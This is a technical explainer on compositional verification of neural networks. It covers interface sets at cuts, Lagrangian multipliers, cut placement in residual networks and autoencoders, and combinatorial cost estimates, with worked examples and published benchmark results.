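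Kolárik and colleagues tested image classifiers with up to 14 layers and medical classifiers with up to eight. On heart-attack networks with more than four layers, the 2025 method never finished, but the new methods still produced explanations. On those with up to four layers, every region found by fixing all the neurons contained the region found by only guiding the solver, although fixing neurons might be expected to make the explained region smaller. They say this is because the area in which the neurons keep their fixed states is still large enough to generalise over, and is defined by more deterministic, convex constraints, which are easier for interpolation to generalise.

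They also tried a layer-by-layer version that is closer to verification with cuts. It looks for a statement about each layer's activations that holds for the sample, carries over from one layer to the next, and guarantees the correct class at the end. These are the same obligations as in a chain of triples, with a single sample as the input set. The solver generates candidate statements from templates, such as an upper or lower bound on one neuron, and checks each one, rather than deriving them by interpolation. With the neuron states fixed, it solved medical benchmarks on which it otherwise mostly timed out, but it timed out on all the image benchmarks.

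### Spurious counterexamples from merged neurons

The term "spurious counterexample" has a different meaning in work that simplifies a network by merging neurons, where it refers to an ordinary input. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) merges neurons to build a smaller network whose output is at least as large as the original's for every input. If the smaller network never exceeds a limit, neither does the original. A counterexample is spurious if it pushes the smaller network's output over the limit but not the original's.

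*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) gives an example in which the output must not exceed 14. For the input (0, 1), the merged network outputs 16, but running the original network once on the same input gives 9, which shows that the counterexample is spurious. A hidden-layer counterexample, however, comes without an input, so a tool has to search for an input that produces those activations or prove that none exists.

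The repair also differs, because the tool splits merged neurons without changing the input and output sets. The 2019 framework runs both networks on the spurious input and looks for a neuron whose value differs greatly from the value of the merged neuron that replaced it. Restoring that neuron may rule out the counterexample, though it can take several splits. In the worst case, the process restores the original network, which can't produce a spurious counterexample. Tightening an interface set has no such stopping point unless the tool eventually rejoins the pieces.

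Elboher and colleagues also avoid repeating work after each split. If the verifier has shown that the merged network has no violation when a certain merged neuron is on, then after splitting that neuron in two, it can skip every case in which both new neurons are on. The verifier can reuse work at a cut in a similar way. If it has proved some of the suffix's cases safe for one interface set, the proof remains valid for any smaller set, so each new round only has to return to the cases that failed.

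## Can the pieces exchange linear multipliers instead of a fixed set?

A tool can verify the pieces without first choosing a half-space at the cut. In Lagrangian decomposition, it assigns each neuron at the cut an adjustable number, called a Lagrange multiplier, and changes these multipliers until the separate problems for the prefix and the suffix agree as closely as possible. The suffix still needs a bounded set of activations, but a coarse box is often enough.

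### Copying the activations

As in the backward analysis, we write the property as g(h) ≥ 0, where g(h) = h1 + h2 − 1 in the running example. Let H be any set that contains every activation the prefix can produce. Verifying the network means showing that g(h) ≥ 0 whenever x is in X, h is in H, and h = N₁(x).

The activations now appear as two copies, N₁(x) for the prefix and h for the suffix, and only the equation h = N₁(x) connects them. Lagrangian decomposition drops this equation and adds λ·(N₁(x) − h) to the quantity being minimised. Here λ is the vector of multipliers, not a ReLU slope as in earlier sections. The problem then separates into two:

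q(λ) = min over x in X of λ·N₁(x) + min over h in H of [g(h) − λ·h].

Every λ gives a sound lower bound. To see why, take any allowed input x and let h = N₁(x). This h lies in H, so

g(N₁(x)) = λ·N₁(x) + [g(h) − λ·h] ≥ q(λ).

A single λ with q(λ) ≥ 0 therefore proves the property, even if the tool guessed λ. The tool can use a proved lower bound for each of the two minima instead of the exact value.

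For the running example with H = [0, 2] × [0, 2], some choices of λ give:

| λ | Prefix minimum | Suffix minimum | q(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | −3 | 0 |

With λ = (0, 0), the multipliers add nothing to the suffix's problem, and the proof fails as it did with the box. With λ = (1, 1), the bound is exact because y − 1 is always 1.

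### From multipliers to half-spaces

Let c be the prefix minimum and d the suffix minimum. Then λ·h ≥ c for every activation h the prefix produces, and g(h) ≥ λ·h + d for every h in H. If c + d ≥ 0, then g(h) ≥ 0 for every h in H with λ·h ≥ c, so these h form an interface set that satisfies both triples.

For λ = (1, 1), the half-space is h1 + h2 ≥ 2. The last three rows of the table give this same half-space because it depends only on the direction of λ. The length of λ sets how steeply the linear bound on g rises, which is why those rows have different values of q.

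### Improving the multipliers

Suppose the minima occur at x\* and h\*. The tool updates the multipliers with a step size α:

λ ← λ + α(N₁(x\*) − h\*).

Liu and colleagues describe multipliers in network verification as shadow prices, and the update works like a price adjustment. If the suffix's copy of h1 is lower than the prefix's, the first multiplier rises, which favours higher values of h1 in the suffix problem and lower values in the prefix problem. The copies therefore tend to move closer together.

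In the running example, start from λ = (0, 0). The suffix minimum is at (0, 0), the spurious counterexample seen earlier. Every input minimizes the prefix objective, so the solver may return any of them. If it returns x = 0, the prefix's copy is (1, 1), and a step of size 1 gives λ = (1, 1). If it returns x = 1, the prefix's copy is (2, 0), and a step of size 0.5 gives λ = (1, 0), where the bound is still −1. In the next round, x = −1 gives the copy (0, 2), the suffix minimum can again be at (0, 0), and another step of size 0.5 gives λ = (1, 1).

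An update may not improve the bound, but the tool can keep the best bound so far and stop at any time. It never has to determine whether some input produces h\*, which can be as hard as answering the original query. If the two copies are equal, the bound is exact and x\* is a worst-case input.

In a chain of pieces, each cut has its own multipliers, written λ_k for the cut after piece k. The problem for a middle piece k is to minimise λ_k·N_k(h) − λ_{k−1}·h over h in that piece's own set H. The problems for all the pieces can be solved at the same time, and each requires only the multipliers for the cuts on either side of its piece.

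The set H matters because the suffix problem has no information about the input. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* that the bound is unlikely to be finite without H. In the running example, removing H leaves λ = (1, 1) as the only choice with a finite bound, because g(h) − λ·h is unbounded below for any other λ.

### What the best multipliers can miss

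Even the best λ can give a bound below the true minimum, and the difference is the duality gap. It arises because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Replacing the image with its hull therefore leaves the minimum of the prefix problem unchanged. Similarly, replacing g with the highest convex function that never exceeds it on H leaves the minimum of the suffix problem unchanged.

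The widened example, with x in [−2, 2], shows a gap caused by the prefix. Let the suffix compute the smaller of h1 and h2 with one ReLU, as h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2), and let the property be y ≤ 1.2. The largest output is 1, at x = 0, so the property holds with a margin of 0.2. But the hull of the image contains (1.5, 1.5), halfway between (0, 3) and (3, 0), where y = 1.5, so no λ gives a bound above −0.3. No single half-space can help either, because any half-space that contains the image also contains this point. Splitting the input at 0 closes the gap.

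The suffix causes a gap when x is again in [−1, 1], y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2), and the property is y ≤ 0.5. The output is always 0, so the true margin is 0.5, but the best multipliers over the box H, (−0.5, −0.5), give a bound of only −0.5.

This failed bound still gives a useful half-space. The prefix minimum is −1, so −0.5(h1 + h2) ≥ −1, or h1 + h2 ≤ 2. The suffix outputs 0 throughout that half-space, so checking the suffix triple there proves the property. A tool should therefore try the half-space as an interface set even if q(λ) is negative. The suffix triple can hold when the multiplier bound fails because it only requires g to be non-negative inside the half-space, while the bound requires a linear function to stay below g on all of H.

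More general multipliers can also remove the gap. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for properties that involve probabilities, replaces λ·h with an arbitrary function λ(h) and proves that the best such function makes the bound exact. For an ordinary network, λ(h) = g(h) makes the bound exact, but then the suffix minimum is 0 and the prefix problem is the original query again, as it is when the safe preimage serves as the interface set. Linear multipliers make the separate problems easier but can leave a gap.

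### Cutting at every layer

Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, used the method to compute bounds quickly on a GPU. They cut the network before every ReLU layer, so each piece after the first contains one ReLU layer and the linear layer that follows it. They replaced each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation. This makes each piece simple to solve, because the minimum for an unstable neuron is always at one of the triangle's three corners. Each round of updates uses operations like those in a forward and a backward pass through the network.

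With these pieces, the best multipliers give exactly the same bound as a linear program with triangle relaxations, so the advantage is speed rather than a tighter bound. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) state the equality as a proposition in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*.

Bunel and colleagues tested the method inside branch and bound on three classifiers of small colour photographs, with a limit of one hour per property. On the deepest network, their better version averaged 385 seconds and timed out on 6.8% of properties. The same search with a commercial linear-programming solver averaged 3,007 seconds and timed out on 54%. But the solver ran on one CPU while the new method used a GPU, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the decomposition.

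De Palma and colleagues also showed how to find good starting multipliers. A backward pass with CROWN gives multipliers whose bound equals CROWN's, and later updates can improve that bound. At a single cut, the starting multipliers are the coefficients that the backward route computes for the suffix. The updates then adjust them to account for the prefix, which a single backward pass can't do.

For example, suppose the property is y ≥ 0.5 for the earlier suffix y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). A slope of 0.25 corresponds to λ = (0.25, 0.25) and gives a lower bound of −0.25 on y − 0.5, so the proof fails. With this λ, the prefix minimum can occur at (1, 1) and the suffix minimum at (0.5, 0.5). A step of size 1 along the difference between these points gives λ = (0.75, 0.75) and raises the bound to 0.25, which proves the property.

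Each update requires solving every piece again, and the improvement shrinks as λ approaches its best value. The 2021 verifier, BaDNB, therefore starts with few updates per case and uses more once splitting neurons improves the bounds less. It computes the ranges of hidden neurons with CROWN once, at the start, because running the multiplier method for every hidden neuron in every case would take too long.

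### Reducing a deep network to two-layer problems

Jordan and colleagues kept the ReLUs exact and used zonotopes for the hidden sets. Each piece then minimises a·z + b·ReLU(z), where z is the vector of inputs to a ReLU layer and a and b are fixed vectors. If the hidden set is a box, the tool can solve this separately for each neuron by checking both ends of its interval and zero. However, even the best multipliers then give only the triangle bound, because the convex hull of a ReLU's graph over an interval is the triangle.

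A zonotope preserves relations between neurons and can give a tighter bound. In the suffix example above, using the exact segment as H gives the true margin of 0.5 with λ = (0, 0). But Jordan and colleagues prove that minimising over a zonotope is equivalent to verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard. Their decomposition therefore turns one deep verification problem into many two-layer ones.

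The ZonoDual algorithm simplifies these problems by grouping the neurons into pairs. A two-dimensional zonotope with m generators has at most 2m corners, so ZonoDual can list every point where the minimum could occur. After updating the multipliers, it merges pairs into larger groups, usually only in the last layers, and computes the final bound with mixed-integer programming.

An experiment on a digit classifier with 960 neurons shows why it helps to use the slow solver only at the end. A thousand updates using pairs took 6 seconds, and one evaluation with larger groups then raised the bound from −16.52 to −11.73 in 1.4 seconds. Fifty further updates with mixed-integer programming took over 150 seconds and raised it only to −10.95. A final evaluation with still larger groups raised it to −5.63 in about 8 seconds.

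ZonoDual's speed relative to linear programming depends on how many neurons each tool bounds. On a digit classifier with 5,196 neurons, ZonoDual with pairs took 10.9 seconds to bound only the output, and the linear program took 4.8 seconds. Bounding every neuron in turn took the linear program 2,132 seconds, while running the 2020 method on every neuron and then ZonoDual took 52 seconds.

Jordan and colleagues also measured how many digit images each method could prove robust. They took the figures for β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, from an earlier paper. The other two methods ran without branching.

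| Network | 2020 decomposition | ZonoDual | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100 neurons | 19.8% (7 s) | 28.5% (24 s) | 69.9% (102 s) |
| 8 layers of 200 neurons | 27.4% (17 s) | 29.7% (26 s) | 73.5% (95 s) |
| Small convolutional | 16.6% (6 s) | 52.6% (38 s) | 72.7% (7 s) |

Zonotopes helped most on the convolutional network, but β-CROWN verified more images there in less time. ZonoDual could also run inside branch and bound, though Jordan and colleagues doubted it would be fast enough to outperform β-CROWN, which may need to solve millions of cases.

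These experiments all cut the network at every layer, so each piece is small. With one or two cuts, each piece would preserve more of the dependence between neurons, but every update could require a full verifier run on each piece.

### What later verifiers kept

Later verifiers kept the multipliers but stopped copying the activations. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) substitutes backwards through the whole network and uses multipliers only for the conditions that neuron splitting adds. In a case where v ≥ 0, for example, subtracting βv with β ≥ 0 cannot raise the quantity being minimised, so the result is still a sound lower bound. If the ranges of the hidden neurons are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program. Tuning those ranges at the same time can give a tighter bound.

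β-CROWN was also faster in practice. Using the branching rule that De Palma and colleagues had developed for BaDNB, it averaged 118 seconds on the smallest of the three photograph classifiers, compared with BaDNB's 309. On the deepest, it averaged 5.7 seconds, compared with 10.5. The BaDNB times came from its own developers, so differences in hardware may account for some of the gap.

α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in 2025, still used β-CROWN's multipliers, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It also included Zhou and colleagues' method, which attaches multipliers to cutting planes. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses multipliers for constraints that involve several neurons. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*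 (2026) uses them to compute bounds from a semidefinite relaxation, which also constrains products of neuron values.

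## Where should the network be cut?

A cut's position determines how many values the interface set must describe and how the work divides between the prefix and the suffix. A cut must also cross every path from the input to the output, so the network's structure limits where it can be placed.

### Skip connections

A computation graph has a node for each operation, such as a convolution or an addition, and an edge wherever one operation passes its result to another. In a plain chain of layers, a single vector passes from each layer to the next, so a cut between any two layers is valid. A skip connection adds a second path, which the cut must also cross.

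The image classifiers used to test CoVeNN consist mostly of residual blocks. In a typical block of this kind, a value z enters and takes two paths:

- The main path applies a convolution, a ReLU and a second convolution, which gives m.
- The residual path applies one convolution, which gives r.

The block then adds m and r and passes the sum to the next block. A cut just before the block carries only z, and a cut just after it carries only m + r. A cut inside the block has to carry two values, such as m and r, or m and z, because the suffix can't compute the sum from m alone.

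Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Training Under Challenge*, apply the same condition to a method for auditing how well training has worked. A sound cut keeps every live tensor, that is, every array of values that the prefix has computed and the suffix still needs. This is demanding for a U-Net, an image-to-image network in which early layers send their results directly to late ones. A cut through the middle must include all of those results, and avoiding this by keeping the connections inside one piece would leave most of the network uncut.

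Carrying a skip connection across a cut adds dimensions to the interface set and can lose the dependence between the two paths. For example, adding a skip connection to the second neuron of the running example gives y = x + ReLU(1 − x) with x in [−1, 1], which always equals 1. A cut just before the addition carries x and the neuron's output, and bounding them with the box [−1, 1] × [0, 2] gives only y in [−1, 3]. If the addition stays in the same piece as the ReLU, a verifier that substitutes back to x gets exactly 1.

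Cutting between blocks is therefore usually better. The largest classifier in the CoVeNN tests has 110 layers, made up of 36 blocks of three convolutions and one more layer at each end. Only 37 of the places between layers are block boundaries, but that still leaves 666 ways to place two cuts.

### CoVeNN's four rules

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* gives four rules for choosing among the valid cuts:

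- **Cut at the input of a layer.** Existing verifiers support the input and output shapes of the resulting pieces.
- **Prefer narrow cuts.** The interface set then has fewer dimensions.
- **Prefer late cuts.** This is meant to reduce the imprecision in computing the interface set. One cut is later than another if every path from the input to it passes through the earlier one.
- **Make each piece as large as the verifier can handle.** The network then needs fewer pieces.

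The argument for cutting late is only partly convincing. An error made at a late cut passes through fewer layers, so later weights are less likely to magnify it. But the prefix is also longer, so the verifier has to relax more unstable ReLUs before it reaches the cut.

The rules can also conflict. In many classifiers the layers get narrower towards the output, so the preferences for narrow and late cuts both favour a cut near the end, but the prefix may then be too large for the verifier. In a network that narrows and then widens again, the narrowest cut is in the middle and any later cut is wider. Making the pieces as large as possible can also force a cut at a wide layer, because extending the piece to the next narrow layer would make it slightly too large to verify.

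The number of layers is a poor guide to how large a piece a verifier can handle. CoVeNN divided the 36-block classifier into three pieces averaging 12 blocks each, although the underlying verifiers ran out of memory on a complete 12-block network. Neuron counts explain the difference better. The three pieces average about 344,000 neurons, while the 12-block network has 627,000 and a six-block network that fit in memory has 283,000.

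Duong and colleagues don't explain how CoVeNN resolves conflicts between the rules, and they leave choosing the rules adaptively for each problem to future work. Their experiments vary the underlying verifier and the refinement settings but never move a cut while keeping everything else fixed, so they don't show how much each rule helps.

### The bottleneck of an autoencoder

An autoencoder is well suited to cutting because its encoder compresses an image into a small set of latent values, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. If no skip connection bypasses these values, cutting there gives a narrow interface with substantial computation on both sides.

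The CoVeNN tests included three variational autoencoders, which are trained to produce latent values that follow a simple distribution. The property to verify was that small changes to an image should not make any pixel of the reconstruction differ too much from the original image. In the wide version, the encoder reduces 16 channels to one at the bottleneck. If the encoder's four-by-four convolution halves the height and width of the 32 × 32 image, as is common, the bottleneck carries 256 values, compared with 4,096 shortly before it.

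A narrow cut also suits CoVeNN's refinement, which selects 128 neurons per round for up to four rounds. Two rounds could cover all 256 values at the bottleneck, but four rounds could cover at most about 5% of a layer with 10,000 values.

CoVeNN proved 19 of the 20 properties of the wide autoencoder when it split the network into two pieces and used NeuralSAT, another GPU-based verifier. Neither NeuralSAT nor α,β-CROWN proved any of them on the whole network. All 20 problems needed refinement, so the initial box was too loose even at this favourable cut.

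A narrow cut is not enough, as the deep autoencoder shows. It has an extra stage of compression, so its bottleneck is probably even narrower, but CoVeNN proved only five of its 20 properties with NeuralSAT and six with α,β-CROWN. On 15 of the problems, refinement continued until the time limit. The running example has only two values at its cut, and a box fails there too, because width doesn't determine how much the proof depends on relations between neurons.

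The verifier must also support the layers in each piece. When CoVeNN used α,β-CROWN instead of NeuralSAT, it proved none of the wide autoencoder's properties. Duong and colleagues suggest the cause is limited support for transposed convolutions, which the decoder uses to enlarge the image, though they also tuned α,β-CROWN only a little.

### Early or late?

With ten unstable neurons on each side of a cut, as in the earlier count, the two proofs together cover at most 2,048 combinations. With 18 before a late cut and two after it, the limit is 2¹⁸ + 2² = 262,148, about a quarter of the limit for the whole network. A late cut therefore makes the suffix easy to analyze, but the prefix is almost as hard to analyze as the original network.

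An early cut has the opposite problem, because it leaves most of the network in the suffix. The suffix's input is an over-approximation of the activations instead of the original input set, and any error at the cut can grow through many layers, although the twelve rotations showed that this growth depends on the weights as well as the depth. Early layers of image networks also tend to be wide, with activations that vary in many directions.

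The best position also depends on how precisely the tool analyzes each piece. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) describes a verifier for Ising machines, special-purpose hardware that searches for the lowest-energy arrangement of many two-state spins. Each unstable ReLU takes at least one spin, and the machines have a limited number. So for a deep network, the method computes a box at the cut with ordinary bound propagation, then runs the Ising search only on the layers after the cut.

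For a digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs, the exact encoding uses 96 binary variables. Cutting after the first hidden layer would leave 32. The method would still be sound but no longer complete, because the box can contain activations that no allowed input produces. It makes sense to cut as early as the hardware allows, so that the exact search covers more of the network. CoVeNN tends to cut late because it also uses its main verifier to bound the prefix. The main experiments in the Ising paper don't test this kind of cut, so its effect on the number of successful proofs is unknown.

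### Bounding every run of layers

Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, uses every cut position instead of choosing one. The method computes a box for the output of every run of consecutive layers and intersects the boxes for the same layer.

To bound one run, the method bounds the slope of each output with respect to each input. If a slope is certainly positive, the output is smallest at the lower end of that input's interval and largest at the upper end. If the sign is uncertain, the method uses the sign at the middle of the slope's range, then widens the output interval on both sides by the steepest possible slope of the opposite sign times the width of the input interval.

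No single choice of cuts is always best, as the running example shows. For x in [−1, 1], h1 has slope 1 and h2 has slope −1. Treating both layers as one run gives y a slope of 0, so its bounds are exactly 2, while boxing the hidden layer gives [0, 4]. In the widened example, with x in [−2, 2], the slope of h1 lies in [0, 1] and that of h2 in [−1, 0], so the slope of y lies in [−1, 1]. The output is 3 at both ends of the input interval, and the correction is 1 × 4, so treating both layers as one run gives [−1, 7]. Boxing the hidden layer gives tighter bounds here. Each neuron's slope has a known sign, so both neurons get the exact range [0, 3], and y lies in [0, 6].

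The algorithm works through the layers in order. At layer l, Meyer bounds the output of every run of consecutive layers that ends there. There are l such runs, one starting at each layer from 1 to l, and each calculation begins with the box already computed for the input of the run's first layer. Meyer then intersects the l results. Every result contains all the real activations, so the intersection does too. Runs that start at layer l + 1 begin with this smaller box.

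A network with L layers has 1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2 runs of consecutive layers. It has 2ᴸ⁻¹ decompositions, because each of the L − 1 gaps between layers either has a cut or doesn't. With ten layers, every piece in the 512 decompositions is one of just 55 runs.

To see why the final box is at least as tight as the one from any single decomposition, follow that decomposition from cut to cut:

- At its first cut, Meyer's box is an intersection that includes the decomposition's own box, so it can't be larger.
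- From there to the next cut, Meyer bounds the same run of layers from a box that is the same size or smaller. The result should also be the same size or smaller, and intersecting it with other boxes can only shrink it.
- The same argument applies at every later cut and at the output.

The second step assumes that a smaller input box never produces a larger output box. Interval arithmetic has this property, but the slope rule can break it if the slope bounds are loose. Suppose the tool bounds the slope of y = −x by [−1, 1.1] on [0, 1] and by [−1, 0.9] on [0, 0.9]. The midpoint of the slope bounds changes sign, and the lower bound on y drops from −1 to −1.71, even though the input box is smaller. Meyer states the guarantee without this assumption, but the guarantee is safe for any bounding method that satisfies the assumption.

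Trying every decomposition doesn't make up for a weaker way of bounding each run. Meyer compared the method with five others on digit classifiers with hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, using 250 images. The table shows how often the new bounds were at least as tight as those of each other method:

| Hidden layers | Interval arithmetic | ReluVal | Neurify | VeriNet | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% |
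| 4 | 100% | 74.8% | 72% | 54% | 54% |
| 6 | 100% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 15.6% | 15.6% |

The last four methods use linear functions to preserve dependence on the input, and the new method's advantage over CROWN disappears as the network gets deeper. On 1,000 larger random ReLU networks, the new bounds were at least as tight as CROWN's in only 0.1% of cases. The new method was also slower, taking 69 seconds on the deepest digit classifier compared with CROWN's 10. Meyer re-implemented the other methods in Matlab without their refinement steps, so the comparison covers only their basic bounds.

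The method's main advantage is that it handles many activation functions, including ones that fall and then rise. On the larger random networks with ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, its bounds were strictly tighter than VeriNet's in 79% of cases. CROWN returned no numerical result on those networks, so comparing the method with CROWN is a poor test of tightness.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) extends the method to networks whose weights are also known only within intervals. For two layers of 20 neurons, the average output width was 201, compared with 263 for a symbolic method related to VeriNet's. The new method took 0.25 seconds and the symbolic one took 368 seconds, and with three layers the symbolic method ran out of memory. The new method's widths still grew quickly, to 2,144 for three layers and about 2.9 million for six. Part of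 that growth is in the true output range, which uncertain weights widen at each layer.

Intersecting results in this way is practical when each run takes little computation. Treating each block of the 36-block classifier as a layer would give 666 runs, far too many if each required branch and bound. A tool could instead compute quick bounds for many runs to compare possible cuts, then use the slower verifier only on the pieces it selects.

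### Dividing a classifier by class

A classifier can also be divided into parallel components, one for each class. Each component reads the original input and scores one class, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score. The components don't need an interface set, but they are no shallower than the original network. They are smaller only if the tool prunes them, and pruning can change the output. Cutting by depth avoids this problem because running the pieces in sequence reproduces the original network exactly.

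Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a test of whether such a division is acceptable. It focuses on inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the predicted class, and has two conditions:

- The combined components must agree with the original classifier on most inputs near the boundary. The experiments allow 10% disagreement.
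- The components must be smaller than the original and different from one another. Each must lose at least 30% of its units, and for any two components, the units they share can make up at most half of all the units that either uses.

The second condition excludes trivial solutions. One pruning method disagreed with the original on only 0.97% of inputs near the boundary, but its components overlapped by up to 99.4%, so they were nearly copies of one another.

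Lee and colleagues use adversarial perturbations and binary search to generate inputs close to the decision boundary. They then learn which units each component should keep, without changing the original weights. Their final test uses the 20% of samples whose two highest class scores are closest.

BERT-small, a language transformer, passed on a dataset with 14 topics, with half the units removed from each component. The disagreement was 5.2%, or 6.4% after a correction for sampling error. It failed on a news dataset with four topics, with 21.3% disagreement. A convolutional network and a vision transformer both failed on small colour photographs. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their decision boundaries under this kind of division, while vision models often don't. They suggest that vision models share features more widely between classes. But BERT-small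 passed only one of its two tests, and the tasks differed in many ways, so this is limited evidence for a general difference between language and vision.

The paper's introduction describes a significant improvement in the scalability of verification, but the experiments include no verification times. Lee and colleagues leave the connection with verification to future work.

Even a division that passes can't replace the original network in a proof. A disagreement rate of 5.2% means the components gave a different answer from the original on about one in 19 of the sampled inputs near the boundary, and a property proved for the components might be false for the original on any of those inputs. Perfect agreement on the samples wouldn't be enough either. Suppose inputs range over [−1, 1] and the components and the original disagree only for x in [0.5, 0.501]. A thousand random samples would miss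 this interval about 61% of the time, but a verifier has to account for it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their sampled set is not a sound over-approximation of the boundary region.

By a theorem in the Ising paper, if the outputs of a pruned network and the original differ by at most τ for every input in the region, their classification margins differ by at most 2τ. A robustness proof for the pruned network therefore transfers to the original if the proved margin exceeds 2τ. For example, a proved margin of 0.5 and a τ of 0.2 guarantee the original a margin of at least 0.1, but a τ of 0.3 would not guarantee robustness. The largest difference in a sample of inputs may be smaller than the true maximum, so τ must be proved. That proof must cover the original network over the whole region, which could take much of the time that pruning was meant to save.

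## When does splitting beat verifying the whole network at once?

Cutting the network can save both time and memory. The time saved depends on how many extra neurons the interface set makes unstable. In the published experiments, most of the benefit seems to have come from using less memory.

### Counting the cases

Suppose a verifier analyzes the whole network and finds u1 unstable neurons in the prefix and u2 in the suffix. In the worst case, it has to check 2^(u1 + u2) combinations of on and off. After a cut, the suffix proof starts from the interface set, and a loose set can make d more of the suffix's neurons unstable. The two proofs together then cover at most

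2^u1 + 2^(u2 + d)

combinations. With ten unstable neurons on each side, the limit for the whole network is 1,048,576. The limit after a cut depends on d:

| d | Combinations after the cut | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 | 512 times |
| 5 | 33,792 | 31 times |
| 8 | 263,168 | 4 times |
| 9 | 525,312 | 2 times |
| 10 | 1,049,600 | none |

Each additional unstable neuron eventually halves the saving. When d reaches u1, the suffix proof alone has as many combinations as the whole network, so the cut saves nothing.

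This happens in the widened running example if the suffix is y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). For x in [−2, 2], h1 + h2 is always at least 2, so the suffix's neuron is always on. Only the two prefix neurons are unstable, so the whole network has four combinations. But over the box [0, 3] × [0, 3], h1 + h2 − 1 ranges from −1 to 5, so d is 1 and the two proofs have 2² + 2¹ = 6 combinations.

The cut should come later when the interface set is looser. With 20 unstable neurons in total and d equal to 5 wherever the cut is, the best cut puts 12 or 13 of them in the prefix. With 12, the count is 2¹² + 2¹³ = 12,288, compared with 33,792 for an even split.

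Extra cuts can increase the number of combinations, because errors tend to grow from one cut to the next. If the 20 unstable neurons are spread evenly over four pieces, and the interface sets add 0, 5, 8 and 10 more to successive pieces, the four proofs have 42,016 combinations in total. This is more than the total for two proofs with a single cut in the middle and d = 5.

A suffix with few neurons limits how many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs a loose set can add to the proof. If the suffix has only 12 ReLUs, its proof covers at most 4,096 combinations. But a very loose set can still make the suffix proof fail.

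### What the count leaves out

The formula counts only one search of the prefix, but proving an interface set can take many. The half-space h1 + h2 ≥ 2 requires one query, while a box requires two for each tightened neuron, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. In the tests described below, CoVeNN usually tightened 128 neurons per round, or 256 inequalities. If each inequality required a full search of a prefix with ten unstable neurons, one round would cover 262,144 combinations, and four rounds would cover as many as the whole-network search.

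This favours an earlier cut. With 256 prefix searches and a d of 5, the best cut puts eight or nine of the 20 unstable neurons in the prefix and reduces the work only about fivefold. In practice, a verifier can prove many of the inequalities without a full search and can share work between queries about the same prefix.

The count for the whole network is often far too high as well, because the state of one neuron can determine the state of another. In the widened example, if x + 1 is negative, then x is below −1 and 1 − x is above 2, so the second neuron must be on. A whole-network verifier can use facts like this to skip cases in later layers, but a separate suffix proof can't unless the interface set records them.

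The 2025 verification competition shows that real searches can be far shorter than the worst case. One of its benchmarks is built from logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and the largest networks have hundreds of ReLUs. Checking even 2¹⁰⁰ combinations one by one would be impossible, but Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 100 problems, including 50 where the tool had to prove that the formula had no solution.

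The formula therefore predicts running times poorly, but the number of unstable neurons still affects them. Relusplitter makes problems harder just by making stable neurons unstable, and a loose interface set has a similar effect on the suffix.

### Prophecy's aircraft proofs

Gopinath and colleagues tested activation patterns as interface sets on their aircraft collision-avoidance network, which belongs to a family called ACAS Xu. They chose three properties, each of which requires the advice "clear of conflict" throughout some region of inputs, and used Reluplex for every proof. Gopinath and colleagues report these times:

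| Property | Direct proof | Proof using patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 5 minutes + 2 minutes |
| 2 | no answer after 12 hours | 1 hour for the first set of parallel jobs; longest remaining job 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | about 5 hours | under 6 minutes for the first set of parallel jobs; longest remaining job 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only property 1 used an interface set in the usual way. Prophecy had found a pattern at the fifth hidden layer that matched all 195 training inputs in the property's region. Gopinath and colleagues had to strengthen the pattern to fix the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons before Reluplex could prove that it guaranteed "clear of conflict". That proof took five minutes, and proving that every input in the region follows the strengthened pattern took another two.

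The comparison is reasonably fair, because the same solver did both the direct and the divided proof. However, the seven minutes don't include mining the patterns, which took about four and a half minutes for all six layers. Including that time reduces the speedup from 4.4 times to about 2.7 times, though the patterns were also available for the other properties.

Prophecy checks patterns over the inputs of the whole network, so the five-minute proof was also not a separate proof about the suffix. Only the two-minute proof used a smaller network. Fixing 48 neurons removes many cases from the search even if the network stays whole, so some of the time saved may come from fixing the neurons rather than from cutting the network.

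This approach also requires all inputs in the region to give the same on/off state for each of the 48 neurons. For the other two properties, even the best mined patterns covered only some of the training inputs in the region. They covered 5,276 of 7,618 inputs for property 2 and 256 of 441 for property 3.

Gopinath and colleagues therefore divided those proofs differently. For each training input that followed the pattern, they recorded the on/off state of every neuron up to the fifth layer. They then used Reluplex to prove the property for every input in the region with the same states, running the queries in parallel. To cover the rest of the region, they drew boxes inside the parts already covered, divided the space outside the boxes, and ran another set of parallel queries.

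These queries split the inputs and the neuron states but did not cut the network, so they are evidence that patterns can help organise a proof, but not that cutting a network saves time.

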